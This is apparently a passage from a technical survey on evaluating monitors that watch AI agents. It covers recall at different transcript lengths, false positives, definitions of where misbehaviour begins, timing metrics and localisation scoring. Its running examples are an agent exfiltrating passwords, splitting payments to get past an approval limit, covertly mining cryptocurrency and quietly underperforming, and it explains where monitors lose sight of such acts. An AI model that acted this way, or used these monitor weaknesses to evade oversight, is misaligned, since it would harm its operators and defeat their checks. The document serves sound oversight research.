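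A monitor doesn't have to choose between contradictory answers, so the effect on it could be smaller. But the experiment shows why a recall curve is specific to the kind of padding used. The theft of a password file has many near matches in a session where the agent spent all day uploading files to the company's own servers, but none in a session spent correcting spelling mistakes. A developer should pad with sessions like those the monitor will see in deployment.

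Blank filler is not a safe way to lengthen a transcript. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that five models did 13.9% to 85% worse on mathematics, question answering and coding as inputs grew. The models still did worse when the irrelevant words were replaced with whitespace or completely hidden from them, so the paper concludes that length itself hurts performance.

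Liu disputes the evidence from hidden text. In the secret-code task, hiding 32,000 tokens of filler while keeping their place in the numbering lowered accuracy by 46 points, but leaving the same filler visible didn't lower it at all. The drop seems to come from the gap in the numbering, which doesn't occur in training. In Liu's tests, about 4,000 tokens of whitespace also cut one model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 59% to 36%, while the same amount of neutral text left it at 57.5%. Liu accepts that length may hurt reasoning even if it doesn't hurt simple retrieval. Monitoring requires judging conduct, so retrieval tests give little reason to expect that length will be harmless.

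### False positives at each length

Padding can change how readily a monitor flags any transcript, including a clean one. Martin and Roger adjusted each prompt until the false positive rate on clean transcripts was below 2%, but they didn't measure the rate precisely. They therefore trust comparisons of the same monitor at different transcript lengths more than comparisons between monitors.

Even when a monitor's false positive rate stays below 2%, changes in it can greatly affect recall. In the normal model of scores from the discussion of ROC curves, a monitor with an area under the curve of 0.99 has a recall of 89% at a false positive rate of 2%, and 58% at a rate of 0.1%. If long transcripts moved this monitor from the first rate to the second just by making it less likely to flag, it would miss almost four times as many acts, even though it separated bad transcripts from clean ones as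 well as before. Lowering the threshold would fix this, but Martin and Roger's monitors answered only yes or no, so they had no threshold to adjust.

This objection does not apply to the position results. When only the command moves and the total length stays the same, the clean version of the transcript does not change, so neither does the false positive rate. The drop when the command is in the middle must therefore mean that the monitor is worse at finding the act there.

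Suspicion can also move the other way. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude models on transcripts of an agent making bank transfers, varying the transcript's length across six ranges and using three positions and four kinds of violation. Each bad transcript had a clean twin without the violation. The monitor rated suspicion from 1 to 5, and the gap was the average rating of the bad transcripts minus that of their clean twins. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this gap shrank to almost nothing above 50,000 tokens. Above 30,000 tokens, the standard monitors even rated clean transcripts as more suspicious than bad ones.

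Matched twins are the right remedy because they give a false positive rate for the same padding at the same length. A gap between averages is less useful to an operator because it doesn't show how many transcripts in each group would cross a given threshold. To restore the gap, Yang and colleagues had one model extract the relevant facts into a ledger and a second model judge only the ledger. The gap then exceeded 1.5 points for most kinds of violation in the longest transcripts. However, the first model's instructions were specific to each kind of violation, so a monitor for unknown misbehaviour could not rely on them.

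Some details of this test make its length curves harder to interpret than the design suggests. In the longest transcripts, added material made up between 53% and 58% of the tokens for three of the four kinds of violation. For the fourth, in which the agent splits a forbidden payment into smaller ones, it made up only 6%, so those transcripts must have been long already. Claude Haiku 4.5 also refused to judge between 80% and 100% of the split-payment transcripts, depending on length. If refusals count as passes, recall on these transcripts is at most 20%, but if they count as flags, recall looks excellent and the monitor may flag too many clean twins to be useful. A length curve needs to show refusals separately, particularly when their share changes with length.

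### Newer monitors

AI companies have released several stronger models since Martin and Roger published in May 2026, but nobody seems to have published the same curves for the newer models. *StepSafe* (October 2026), a study of monitors that judge an agent's actions before they run, notes that its test transcripts are short, with few actions before the harmful one, and calls for longer ones. Better long-context training may have reduced the losses, but the fine-tuning results suggest that progress on one kind of long text may not carry over to another.

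How a company deploys a monitor can matter as much as the model behind it. According to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, one of its two offline monitors of internal traffic runs on Opus 4.6 and reads only the agent's latest output. The length of the earlier transcript can hardly affect this monitor, but it also lacks that context. The other runs on Opus 4.8, also reads what came before, and checks a quarter of the impactful tool calls from common coding agents. This is repeated monitoring, and the relevant curve is recall for Opus 4.8 at that sampling rate.

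Recall for one monitor can also differ from recall for the whole pipeline. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attack transcripts, but not how many of those reach human review, since later filters can discard them. If a first monitor flags 70% of the bad long transcripts and a second one rereads those in full and passes on 70% of them, human reviewers see 49% of the bad transcripts. A second monitor that read only the flagged passage and a few steps around it would have much less text to search, but it would depend on the first monitor having marked the right place.

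## Where misbehaviour begins and how soon it is flagged

To check whether a monitor marked the right place, a tester has to know where the misbehaviour begins. That step is the onset, and it is also the reference point for deciding whether a flag came in time. In the running example the onset looked obvious, because the agent sends off the password file in one step and does ordinary debugging before and after it. With a little more history it becomes debatable. Suppose that three of the transcript's 400 steps matter:

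- step 60: the agent misreads a configuration file and notes down an outside address as the company's backup server;
- step 180: it plans to back up a whole folder, passwords included, to that address, although a tool has just warned that the address is unverified;
- step 200: it uploads the folder.

Each of these steps is the onset under some definition that researchers use.

### Three definitions of onset

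The simplest choice is to say that misbehaviour begins at the first visible violation. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for monitors of coding agents, marks the first step at which the agent departs from its authorised task in a way that causes or risks harm. In the example, this is step 200, when the folder leaves the company.

*OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 31,264 agent runs, places the onset at the earliest recoverable step where an intervention could plausibly have prevented the problem. This can be well before anything visibly goes wrong. Under this rule alone, the onset would always be step 1, because stopping the agent there would prevent any problem, so annotators must also cite evidence from the transcript. They would probably choose step 180, where the agent ignores a warning, over step 60, where it has made only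 a small slip that it could still notice.

Research on debugging agents looks for the decisive error. For Qi and colleagues, this is the earliest step whose correction would have made a failed run succeed, assuming the steps before it stayed the same and the rest of the run went well. If the agent had read the address correctly at step 60, the folder would have gone to the company's own server, so the decisive error is at step 60.

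The same flag, raised at step 190, can therefore be early or very late:

| Definition | Onset | Flag at step 190 |
|---|---|---|
| First visible violation | 200 | 10 steps early |
| Earliest step where intervention could prevent the harm | 180 | 10 steps late |
| Earliest step whose correction would change the outcome | 60 | 130 steps late |

The best definition depends on what the flag is for. A safeguard that blocks harmful actions has to act at step 200, while a supervisor who can pause the agent would want to hear about step 180. Step 60 matters most to an engineer trying to keep the agent from repeating the mistake. It would be unfair to expect a monitor to flag that step, because nobody could yet tell that the slip would matter.

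The decisive error is also the hardest of these to define precisely. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that looks for such errors while agents are still working, gives a formula that picks the first step at which some correct action, followed by some continuation the agents could have produced, leads to success. Read literally, the formula picks the first step of almost any task the agents can solve. The paper also describes the decisive error in words, as the earliest one from which the agents could no longer recover. But the agent in the example could have checked the address as late as step 199, so this description moves the decisive error from step 60 to step 200.

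Qi and colleagues have annotators set aside mistakes that the agent later repaired. Of the 331 non-decisive errors in their sample of failed runs, agents later repaired 205, and another 22 stayed in place but did no damage. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) avoids the counterfactual and selects the step that introduced the error responsible for the failure, which leaves the annotator to decide what "responsible" means.

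A more basic problem for monitoring is that decisive errors, as originally defined, exist only in failed runs, but agents can also misbehave in runs that succeed. For example, an agent can fix the bug it was asked to fix and also steal passwords. In OpenClawBench, a language model labelled 2,904 of the 31,135 runs that passed the task's automatic check (9.3%) as containing unreliable or unsafe conduct. A developer could instead look for the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the harm, but would have to label the transcripts again.

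### How well people agree on the onset

People agree less about when misbehaviour started than about whether it occurred. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* examines language models that repeat themselves until they run out of tokens. Another language model labelled the responses that contained such a loop and marked where each loop began. Human reviewers confirmed 97% to 99% of these labels, depending on the model tested, but kept the marked starting point in only 74% to 92% of the confirmed cases, even though a loop is much easier to locate than a bad decision.

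Annotators also seem to agree less on longer and more technical transcripts. Qi and colleagues had three people mark the decisive error in each run. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.91 for customer service runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120 steps. Agreement on StepShield's runs was 0.82, but the researchers had told a language model at which step to misbehave, so each run had a correct answer before anyone labelled it.

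For OpenClawBench, the language model placed the onset within one step of where the human placed it in 97 of the 103 runs that both labelled anomalous. This agreement may mean little, because the runs may be very short. The paper's inventory lists 43,750 steps, and if that covers the whole collection, an average run has fewer than two steps, which makes agreement to within one step almost automatic.

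Errors in the labels limit how precisely anyone can measure timing. If a label marks the onset two steps late, a monitor that flags the true onset looks two steps early, and some metrics would count its flag as a false alarm.

### Early intervention rate, signed delay and tokens saved

Felicia and colleagues propose three timing metrics. Let *o* be the onset and *d* the first step that the monitor flags.

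- The early intervention rate is the share of detected bad transcripts in which the flag falls between *o* and *o* + *k*. They set *k* to 3, so the window covers the onset and the next three steps.
- The signed delay is *d* − *o*, averaged over the detected bad transcripts. A negative value means that the flags came before the onset on average.
- Tokens saved is the share of the text from the onset to the end of the transcript that comes at or after the flag. The average covers only transcripts in which the flag came at or after the onset.

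For example, suppose misbehaviour begins at step 10 in each of four bad transcripts, all with 20 steps of equal length. A monitor first flags one transcript at step 4, another at step 10 and a third at step 12, and it never flags the fourth. Two of the three detections fall inside the window, so the early intervention rate is 67%. The delays are −6, 0 and 2 steps, with a mean of −1.3. Only the flags at steps 10 and 12 count towards tokens saved. They save 100% and 82% of the text from step 10 onward, an average of 91%.

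The mean delay doesn't describe any of the three detections, because early and late flags partly cancel out. A monitor that flagged ten steps early half the time and ten steps late the other half would have a mean delay of zero. The shares of flags before, inside and after the window are more informative.

### What StepShield found

StepShield has 9,429 runs, which language models generated from 127 patterns of real incidents. Many come in matched pairs, where the agent completes a task faithfully in one run and misbehaves on the same task in the other. For their main test, Felicia and colleagues held out 108 pairs built from incident patterns they hadn't used to develop the monitors. Each monitor received one step at a time, before the agent carried it out, and only its first flag counted.

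The comparison covered a set of 847 text patterns, a list of 23 types of behavioural constraint, a language-model judge (GPT-4.1 mini), and a hybrid that used the judge only when the text patterns were inconclusive. The last column is recall multiplied by the early intervention rate.

| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | Early intervention rate | Mean signed delay (steps) | Share of all bad runs flagged in the window |
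|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 86% | 78% | 23% | −5.0 | 0.20 |
| Behavioural constraints | 24% | 25% | 8% | −5.3 | 0.02 |
| Hybrid | 76% | 44% | 40% | −2.7 | 0.30 |
| Language-model judge | 95% | 5.6% | 89% | −0.4 | 0.85 |

The text patterns had a recall of 86%, but only 23% of their detections fell inside the window, according to Felicia and colleagues. Flagging every run at a random step would have achieved 24%. Most of the flags came before the agent had done anything wrong.

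These false alarms still count towards recall by transcript. The patterns flagged 78% of the clean runs. If harmless steps in bad runs triggered the patterns just as often, false alarms alone would give a recall of about 78%, and only eight points of the measured recall would come from detecting misbehaviour.

A monitor that ignored the content and flagged each step with a probability of 11% would have produced much the same result. In a run of 13 steps, StepShield's average length, it would raise at least one flag 78% of the time, so its recall would be 78%. If the misbehaviour starts at step 7, the first flag has a 50% chance of coming before it and a 19% chance of landing in the window from step 7 to step 10. The early intervention rate would therefore be 19/78, or 24%.

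The judge's timing was far better. About 93% of its detections came at or after the onset, usually on the exact step, and 7% came too early. It was less punctual on data theft, the kind of misbehaviour in the running example, where 78% of its detections fell in the window. That figure comes from about 18 runs. (At a false positive rate of 5.6%, the judge would still flag about 56,000 clean transcripts in the running example.)

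### Why the timing has to be multiplied by recall

The early intervention rate leaves out the transcripts that a monitor misses, so a monitor that caught only one of 100 bad transcripts, at exactly the right step, would score 100%. Multiplying the rate by recall gives the share of all bad transcripts flagged in time, which was 0.85 for the judge and 0.20 for the text patterns.

The correction can also change which monitor looks best. Felicia and colleagues tried other models as the judge on the same 216 runs. OpenAI's o4-mini had an early intervention rate of 97%, Claude Opus 4 had 93% and GPT-4.1 mini had 89%. But o4-mini missed more bad runs than the others. Multiplying each rate by the model's recall gives 0.85, 0.86 and 0.85, respectively. o4-mini stood out more for its false positive rate, which was 0.9%, against 5.6% for the other two.

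The tokens-saved measure is even more selective because it excludes every premature flag. Most of the text patterns' flags were premature, and with those left out, the patterns scored 79%, not far behind the judge's 91%.

### Thirteen steps and a window of three

StepShield's runs have between 3 and 20 steps. A four-step window, including the onset, covers almost a third of an average run but only 1% of a 400-step transcript. An early intervention rate of 24% would be no better than chance on these runs but impressive in the running example.

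On a larger set of 1,278 runs, the judge's early intervention rate fell from 71% for runs of 3 to 8 steps to 47% for runs of 15 to 20. This decline is difficult to interpret because some of it must come from the window covering a smaller part of a longer run. The text patterns' rate also fell, from 34% to 18%, although their timing was already hardly better than random.

The judge also did much worse overall on the larger set. Its recall was about 62%, its false positive rate 36% and its early intervention rate 59%, so it flagged only 37% of all bad runs in the window. The text patterns flagged just 19% of the clean runs there, so they had a lower false positive rate than the judge, whereas on the smaller set they had a higher one. Felicia and colleagues blame the clean runs, which they generated from the same templates they had used to develop the patterns. They think this made the runs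 unusually easy for the patterns and hard for the judge. This may explain the false positives, but it doesn't explain why the judge missed so many more bad runs. The 89% is therefore weak evidence of how a judge would do on other transcripts. There is much stronger evidence for the finding that a monitor can have good recall even when the timing of its flags is random.

The early intervention rate also depends on the width of the window. On the larger set, the judge's rate rose from 34% with a window of one step after the onset to 91% with ten. Felicia and colleagues chose three steps because they consider it a typical delay before a person or an automatic switch can stop an agent. They support this partly with a survey of intrusion detection systems from 2000, which can't have measured how many steps a modern agent takes before someone reacts. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in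 LLM Reasoning* (2026), which monitors long conversations for a drop in quality, uses a much wider window and counts a detection if the alarm comes within 33 turns of the change.

It is better to choose the window by how quickly the harm is complete. An agent that secretly mines cryptocurrency does a little more damage with every step, so a flag three steps late still prevents most of it, and tokens saved is a reasonable measure of the benefit. Theft of a password file is over in one step. If the upload happens at step 200, a monitor that reads the action before it runs can block it. Flags at steps 201 to 203 would also count as early intervention, even though the file is already gone, and with steps of equal length, the flag at step 201 would save 99.5% of the tokens. For an irreversible act, the figure to report is the share of cases flagged before the act took effect.

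### Flags that come before the onset

Under StepShield's rules, a flag before the onset counts as a detection for recall but gets no credit for timing. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* treats an alarm before the change as false. These rules make sense if early flags are coincidences, as most of those from the text patterns were. But in the running example, an early flag at step 185, raised because the agent had just ignored a warning, would be the most useful one.

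Engineers who look for anomalies in streams of sensor or server data have often taken the opposite approach and rewarded early alarms. The best-known example is the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, introduced in *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2015). It draws a window around each anomaly, counts only the first alarm inside the window, and gives a larger reward the earlier that alarm comes. With the default weights, the reward is

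2/(1 + e^(5*y*)) − 1,

where *y* is −1 at the start of the window and 0 at its end. Alarms after the window get a negative score that grows with distance, and missing a window altogether brings a separate penalty.

The score depends heavily on where the window lies. *No Free Lunch But A Cheaper Supper* (2019) calls the choice of windows the method's main drawback. It describes windows centred on the anomaly, with a recommended width of 10% of the data divided by the number of anomalies. In the running example, the window therefore covers 40 steps, from step 180 to step 220. An alarm at step 180 scores 0.99, one at step 200, when the passwords are uploaded, scores 0.85, and one at step 215, 15 steps after the upload, still scores 0.30.

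*Anomaly Detection in Predictive Maintenance* (2021) describes the window as coming before the anomaly, which suits machines that people want to repair before they break. If the window ran from step 160 to step 200, the alarm at step 215 would score about −0.7 instead. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) points out that speed may matter most in security monitoring, while finding the whole of a fault may matter more in industrial quality control.

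Numenta's reward can give credit for lucky early alarms, a weakness that matters more for agents than for machines. A worn bearing vibrates before it fails, so an alarm shortly before the failure is probably a response to the vibration. An agent may show no sign of what it is about to do, in which case an early alarm would be luck.

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* tests whether a monitor gives early warning by comparing it with random alarms. It sets each monitor's threshold so that at most 5% of healthy responses in a separate validation set raise an alarm. It then measures how often the first alarm in a failing response comes before the onset of the failure, and how often that would happen if the alarms fell at random. On two of the three language models tested, Apertus and Llama, activation probes gave warning before more than half of the repetition loops they detected, well above the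 random rate. The median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens ahead. On Mistral, most first alarms came after the loop had started. Six simple rules based on text or model confidence did little better than random alarms.

The usual scores would not have shown this. A rule that fired only when a response reached the token limit had an almost perfect ROC area, because every looping response reaches the limit, but it fired too late to warn anyone. The researchers ranked 27 probes by ROC area and again by the share of the 256 tokens before the onset that each probe flagged, and the two rankings agreed only weakly.

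Agent transcripts allow an even more direct comparison if each bad transcript is paired with a matching clean one. Suppose a monitor raises its first flag in the 20 steps before the misbehaviour begins in 30% of bad transcripts. If it also raises its first flag in the same 20 steps in 28% of the matching clean transcripts, almost none of those early flags are warnings of misbehaviour.

### Distance from the decisive error

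AgentForesight reads a run step by step, without seeing later steps, and either lets it continue or raises an alarm and names the step with the decisive error. Its timing measure, the absolute step shift, is the distance between the named step and the true one, averaged over the bad runs that the system detects. This measure does not distinguish early flags from late ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested their 7-billion-parameter model on runs in mathematics, coding and research tasks. Its average shift was 0.59 steps, against 1.77 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the general models they compared. It raised alarms in 2.4% of the safe runs, against 43.2%. The lower rate of false alarms is probably the more important result for anyone who wants to use such a system.

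Step shift, like the early intervention rate, has the weakness of leaving out missed cases. AgentDebug, a method that reads the whole run, had a shift of 1.00 on the research tasks, better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.31. But its F1 for naming the exact step was 2.8%, compared with 41.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so it can have named the right step only a few times. On the mathematics problems it detected no bad runs, so it had no step shift.

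Dropping the sign from the step shift also causes problems, because the score no longer shows whether a flag was early or late. In one of the paper's examples, a search agent returns the wrong town at step 3. Gemini 3 Flash flagged step 2, where another agent was still planning, which gives a step shift of 1. AgentForesight flagged step 5 but identified the right agent. The paper presents its answer as the successful one, although its step shift is 2.

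Step shift also doesn't really measure delay. A system that raised its alarm at step 300 and correctly named step 200 as the start of the misbehaviour would have a shift of zero, even though the alarm came 100 steps too late to stop anything. To judge timing, a developer needs the step at which the alarm went off. The step the system named is used to assess localisation, for which the developer has to decide how large an error to tolerate.

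### Misbehaviour with no single location

All of these metrics assume that the misbehaviour starts at a particular step. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) object that danger in long runs often builds up over many steps, and they call labels for single steps "conceptually incomplete". Their system, *TRACES*, estimates risk as a run unfolds.

The main TRACES example only partly supports the claim that misbehaviour has no definite onset. An agent adds details to a list of business contacts, records personal information, uses access tokens for increasingly sensitive operations, and finally creates a checkout session without asking for confirmation. TRACES's risk score rises sharply at step 6 of 10, before the checkout. But the unconfirmed checkout is a visible violation at a definite step, and the earlier steps are warning signs. The example therefore shows that a monitor can detect risk before a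 violation occurs.

*Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* presents 50 tasks, including fraud and harassment, in which every action looks harmless and only the combination is harmful. The best language models distinguished malicious sequences from benign ones with up to 86% accuracy, and did clearly better when they could judge the overall harmful instruction directly.

Even when people can name a step where misbehaviour begins, they may have several to choose from. Suppose that payments above $1,000 need approval and an agent pays a $1,200 bill in six parts of $200. The total passes the limit with the sixth payment, but the pattern becomes visible with the second, and the agent may have planned it before the first. A flag on the fourth payment is two payments early if misbehaviour begins at the sixth, and two late if it begins at the second. An early intervention rate or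 a signed delay for such a case therefore mostly reflects which step the annotator chose. If an agent does slightly worse work than it could from start to finish, there are no candidate steps to choose from.

Recall and the per-transcript false positive rate are still meaningful without an onset, because they need only a verdict on the whole run. Some timing measures also work without one. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) reports the fraction of a run that has passed when the monitor correctly raises an alarm. Li and colleagues use an early detection rate, the share of unsafe runs flagged before the final step.

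Both measures reward monitors that flag too much. On ATBench, a collection of 1,000 agent runs, the small model Qwen3-4B classified every run as unsafe when given the complete run. Its early detection rate was 54%, higher than the 41% and 48% of the two versions of TRACES. Another version of TRACES, which Li and colleagues trained to treat every stage of an unsafe run as unsafe, reached 87%, but the precision of its early alerts was only 57% in a collection where half the runs are unsafe.

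Li and colleagues therefore add a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold: the area under the ROC curve, averaged over measurements after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of each run. Qwen3-4B scored 0.50, which is chance level, and the better version of TRACES scored 0.82. Over-flagging doesn't inflate this score, but recognising risky tasks might. ATBench runs average nine turns, so at the 20% mark the monitor has processed only about two. If it can already separate unsafe runs from safe ones, it may be responding to the task rather than to anything the agent did. Testing on pairs of safe and unsafe runs with the same task would rule this out.

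When harm happens in parts, a developer can also measure how much of it was still preventable. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) labels a set of steps that jointly contributed to a failure, rather than a single step. A developer could also label a set, but without the paper's requirement that each step be an error in its own right, which would exclude the harmless-looking steps. If the monitor stops the fourth payment before it goes through, $600 of the $1,200 is still in the account, so half the harm was preventable, wherever the annotator puts the onset.

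OpenClawBench's guidelines let annotators leave the onset blank when the evidence doesn't support a precise location. A timing metric can then cover only the remaining transcripts, and it needs to be reported with the number of transcripts excluded. If 40 of the 100 bad transcripts in the running example had no clear onset, an early intervention rate of 89% would describe at most 60 of them, and those would probably be the easier ones to catch.

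## What counts as finding the right passage

Even when a passage of misbehaviour has a clear start and end, a tester has to decide how close a flag must be to count as a hit. The same flags can get a very good or very poor localisation score depending on this matching rule.

### Four matching rules

The strictest common rule, exact step, requires the monitor to name the step where the agent misbehaved. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) aims to trace failures in teams of AI agents to a single agent at a single step. A looser rule accepts any flag within *k* steps of the misbehaviour.

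The other two rules compare stretches of text. Under any overlap, a flagged stretch is a hit if it shares at least one token with the misbehaving passage. Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well the two coincide:

IoU = shared length / combined length,

where the combined length counts the shared part once. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap, and testers set a minimum for a hit, often 0.5.

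In the running example, suppose the password theft takes up 200 of the 1,250 tokens in step 200. The rules then treat five possible flags like this:

| What the monitor flags | Exact step | Within 3 steps | Any overlap | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 200 tokens of the passage | hit | hit | hit | 1.00 |
| 20 of those tokens | hit | hit | hit | 0.10 |
| All of step 200 | hit | hit | hit | 0.16 |
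| All of step 202 | miss | hit | miss | 0 |
| The whole transcript as one stretch | miss | miss | hit | 0.0004 |

With a minimum IoU of 0.5, only the first flag is a hit, although the second and third would also lead a reviewer to the theft within minutes. Counting any overlap as a hit is too lenient, because a flag on the entire transcript would then count. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) describes the same problem in images, where a very large box always counts as a hit if the minimum IoU is zero.

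*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to scoring image analysis, recommends IoU when the user wants a rough outline of the target, with a minimum IoU that depends on the application. When only the position matters, it offers looser rules, such as whether a marked point lies inside the target. A reviewer looking for a password theft mostly needs the position. Where the passage starts and ends matters more to someone who wants to extract it, for instance as a training example.

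Readers should also check the formula behind a localisation score. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) describes how a well-known 2018 challenge on finding cells in images redefined precision as true positives divided by the sum of true positives, false positives and false negatives. That is the formula for IoU, and later papers also called it precision. A monitor with 8 hits, 2 false flags and 10 misses has a precision of 80%, but the challenge's formula gives 40%.

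### Why small targets are punished

If a flag has the right length *L* but starts *s* tokens too late, the two stretches share *L* − *s* tokens and together cover *L* + *s*, so

IoU = (*L* − *s*) / (*L* + *s*).

If a monitor marks a passage of the right length but 10 tokens out of place, the intersection over union (IoU) is 190/210, or 0.90, for a 200-token passage and 10/30, or 0.33, for a 20-token one. The IoU stays at 0.5 or above if the shift is no more than a third of the passage's length, so at most 66 tokens for the longer passage and 6 for the shorter.

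Two careful annotators could easily disagree by ten tokens about where a passage starts, a difference that doesn't matter to a reviewer. A monitor that exactly matched one annotator's 20-token passage might then score 0.33 against the other's.

The effect is stronger in images, where a box can be off in two directions at once. In *A Normalized Gaussian Wasserstein Distance for Tiny Object Detection*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) showed that shifting a 6-by-6-pixel box by one pixel both horizontally and vertically reduced its IoU to 0.53, and a shift of four pixels each way reduced it to 0.06. For a 36-by-36 box, the same shifts gave 0.90 and 0.65.

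Their alternative treats each box as a bell-shaped distribution centred on the box and measures how far apart the two distributions are. For a stretch of text with centre *c* and length *L*, and a flag with centre *c*′ and length *L*′, the same idea gives

distance = √((*c* − *c*′)² + ((*L* − *L*′)/2)²)

similarity = exp(−distance/*C*).

A 10-token shift now has the same effect on a passage of any length, and a flag that just misses the passage still gets some credit. *Shape-IoU* (2023) describes a simpler related measure, dot distance, which uses only the distance between the centres, divided by the average target size in the dataset.

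The weakness of such scores is that somebody has to choose *C*. If *C* is 1,250 tokens, the average length of a step, a 10-token shift scores 0.99. A flag on all of step 200 scores 0.66 if the theft is in the middle of the step, and a flag on step 202 scores 0.13. If *C* is 100 tokens, the 10-token shift scores 0.90 and the flag on all of step 200 scores 0.005. Wang, Yang and colleagues set *C* to the average size of the objects in their aerial photographs, because that worked best.

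Their evidence also concerns training more than scoring. Using the new measure instead of IoU to choose which candidate boxes a detector should learn from raised its average precision from 11.1 to 16.1. This shows that the measure is a better training signal for tiny objects, but it doesn't test whether the measure ranks finished detectors more sensibly, because average precision normally uses IoU to decide which boxes are hits.

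Matching by step is an easier solution for most agent misbehaviour. The flag's exact position within the step and the length of the passage then make no difference.

### How lenient rules inflate scores

When testers match by step and allow a tolerance of a few steps, lucky hits are far more likely in short transcripts than in long ones. StepShield's timing window has the same problem. With a tolerance of three steps, seven steps count as hits, the right one and three on either side. One random guess is therefore a hit up to 29% of the time in a 24-step transcript (less if the target is near the start or end) and less than 2% of the time in a 400-step transcript.

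A score for localisation within three steps therefore means little unless it is compared with the score from random guessing. A tester can estimate the random-guessing score by moving each transcript's flags to random steps within that transcript and scoring them again.

Radiologists use similar tolerances when they test how well people or software find lesions. *Investigation of viewing procedures for interpretation of breast tomosynthesis image volumes* accepted marks up to three slices above or below a lesion in a three-dimensional breast scan. *Artificial intelligence software to detect small hepatic lesions on hepatobiliary-phase images* required a mark to be within three quarters of the liver lesion's diameter from its centre, and no more than 3 mm away.

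A sensible tolerance depends on how much of the transcript a reviewer will read around a flag. Seven average steps take about 27 minutes to read. A developer should require the exact step if reviewers read only the flagged step, or if a safeguard blocks single actions.

In *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that looks for the steps that made an agent's run fail. On 44 failed runs, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, the system flagged a step within one step of 66% of the annotated failures and within three steps of 83%. Because a single failure may span several steps, they first merged adjacent faulty steps into one group and counted the group as found if a flag fell near any step in it.

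Like the early intervention rate, these percentages leave out the runs in which a system reported nothing. A version that used only fixed rules reported something in 25 of the 44 runs and found 22 of the 46 failures in them, or 48%. AgentRx, a competing system, reported something in 43 runs and found 35 of the 77 failures in them, or 45%. Out of all 78 failures, however, the fixed rules found 28% and AgentRx found 45%.

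The measure doesn't penalise wrong flags either. Since every run in the test had failed, a system that flagged every step of every run would score 100% on both detection and localisation.

### Point adjustment

Some rules are lenient in a less obvious way. Researchers who look for anomalies in sensor and server data have long scored each point in time separately, although a fault may last for hundreds of points. In 2018 they began to use point adjustment. If a detector flags any point of an anomalous event, the scorer treats the whole event as flagged before computing precision and recall. The reasoning is that one alert during a fault may be enough for someone to react.

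*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives an example in which the adjustment raises recall from 0.20 to 0.79, precision from 0.75 to 0.92 and F1 from 0.32 to 0.85. The detector's output is the same in both cases.

Kim and colleagues, in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021), showed by theory and experiment that this adjustment can make even random scores look like a state-of-the-art method. Suppose an agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during 100 of a transcript's 400 steps, and a monitor flags 2% of steps at random. The probability that at least one flag falls among the 100 steps is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. When that happens, the monitor gets credit for all 100 steps and has only about six false flags on the other 300. Its precision is then 94%, recall 100% and F1 0.97. Without the adjustment, the expected precision is 25%, recall 2% and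 F1 0.04.

The problem with the adjustment is that it counts a lucky flag inside the event as 100 true positives, but an unlucky flag outside it as only one false positive.

Point adjustment distorts results least for brief events. The same random flags find a one-step event only 2% of the time, and the event has no other steps for the adjustment to credit. In the running example, point adjustment therefore does no harm if the monitor scores steps. It would do harm if the monitor scored tokens, because random flags on 2% of tokens would include at least one token of a 200-token passage 98% of the time.

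Sørbø and Ruocco, in *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), compare several repairs:

- The scorer can credit an event only if a flag falls within its first *k* steps. With *k* = 5, the random monitor would find the mining 10% of the time.
- It can require the monitor to flag at least K% of the event, a rule known as PA%K that Kim and colleagues proposed. At 20%, the random monitor would need 20 flags among the 100 steps and would almost never succeed.
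- It can credit only the steps from the first hit onwards, so that early flags earn more. This does little to stop lucky hits near the start.

When a single warning during the event is enough, Sørbø and Ruocco prefer a composite F-score, which combines the share of events found with precision measured point by point. The random monitor would still find the mining 87% of the time, but its precision would stay at about 25%.

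### Range-based precision and recall

Tatbul, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Precision and Recall for Time Series*, score whole events and let the user decide how much each aspect of a hit is worth. Recall for one event is

α × *E* + (1 − α) × γ × *O*.

*E* is 1 if any flag overlaps the event and 0 otherwise. *O* is the share of the event that the monitor flagged. γ is 1 if that share is one continuous stretch, and typically 1/*x* if it is split into *x* pieces. The user chooses α, between 0 and 1, to weight finding the event at all against covering it. Overall recall is the average over all events, so a long event doesn't count more than a short one.

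If a monitor flags 25 of the 100 mining steps in one block, its recall for that event is 0.25 with α = 0, 0.63 with α = 0.5 and 1 with α = 1. If the 25 steps are in five separate blocks, γ is 0.2, and recall falls to 0.05 with α = 0 and 0.53 with α = 0.5 but stays at 1 with α = 1.

*O* can also depend on where in the event the flagged steps fall. With a front-end bias, the steps of a four-step event have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, so flagging only the first step earns 40% of *O* and flagging only the last earns 10%. Tatbul and colleagues recommend this bias where an early response matters, as in cancer detection. They recommend a back-end bias where the response is irreversible, such as firing a missile, because it is then better to wait until one is certain.

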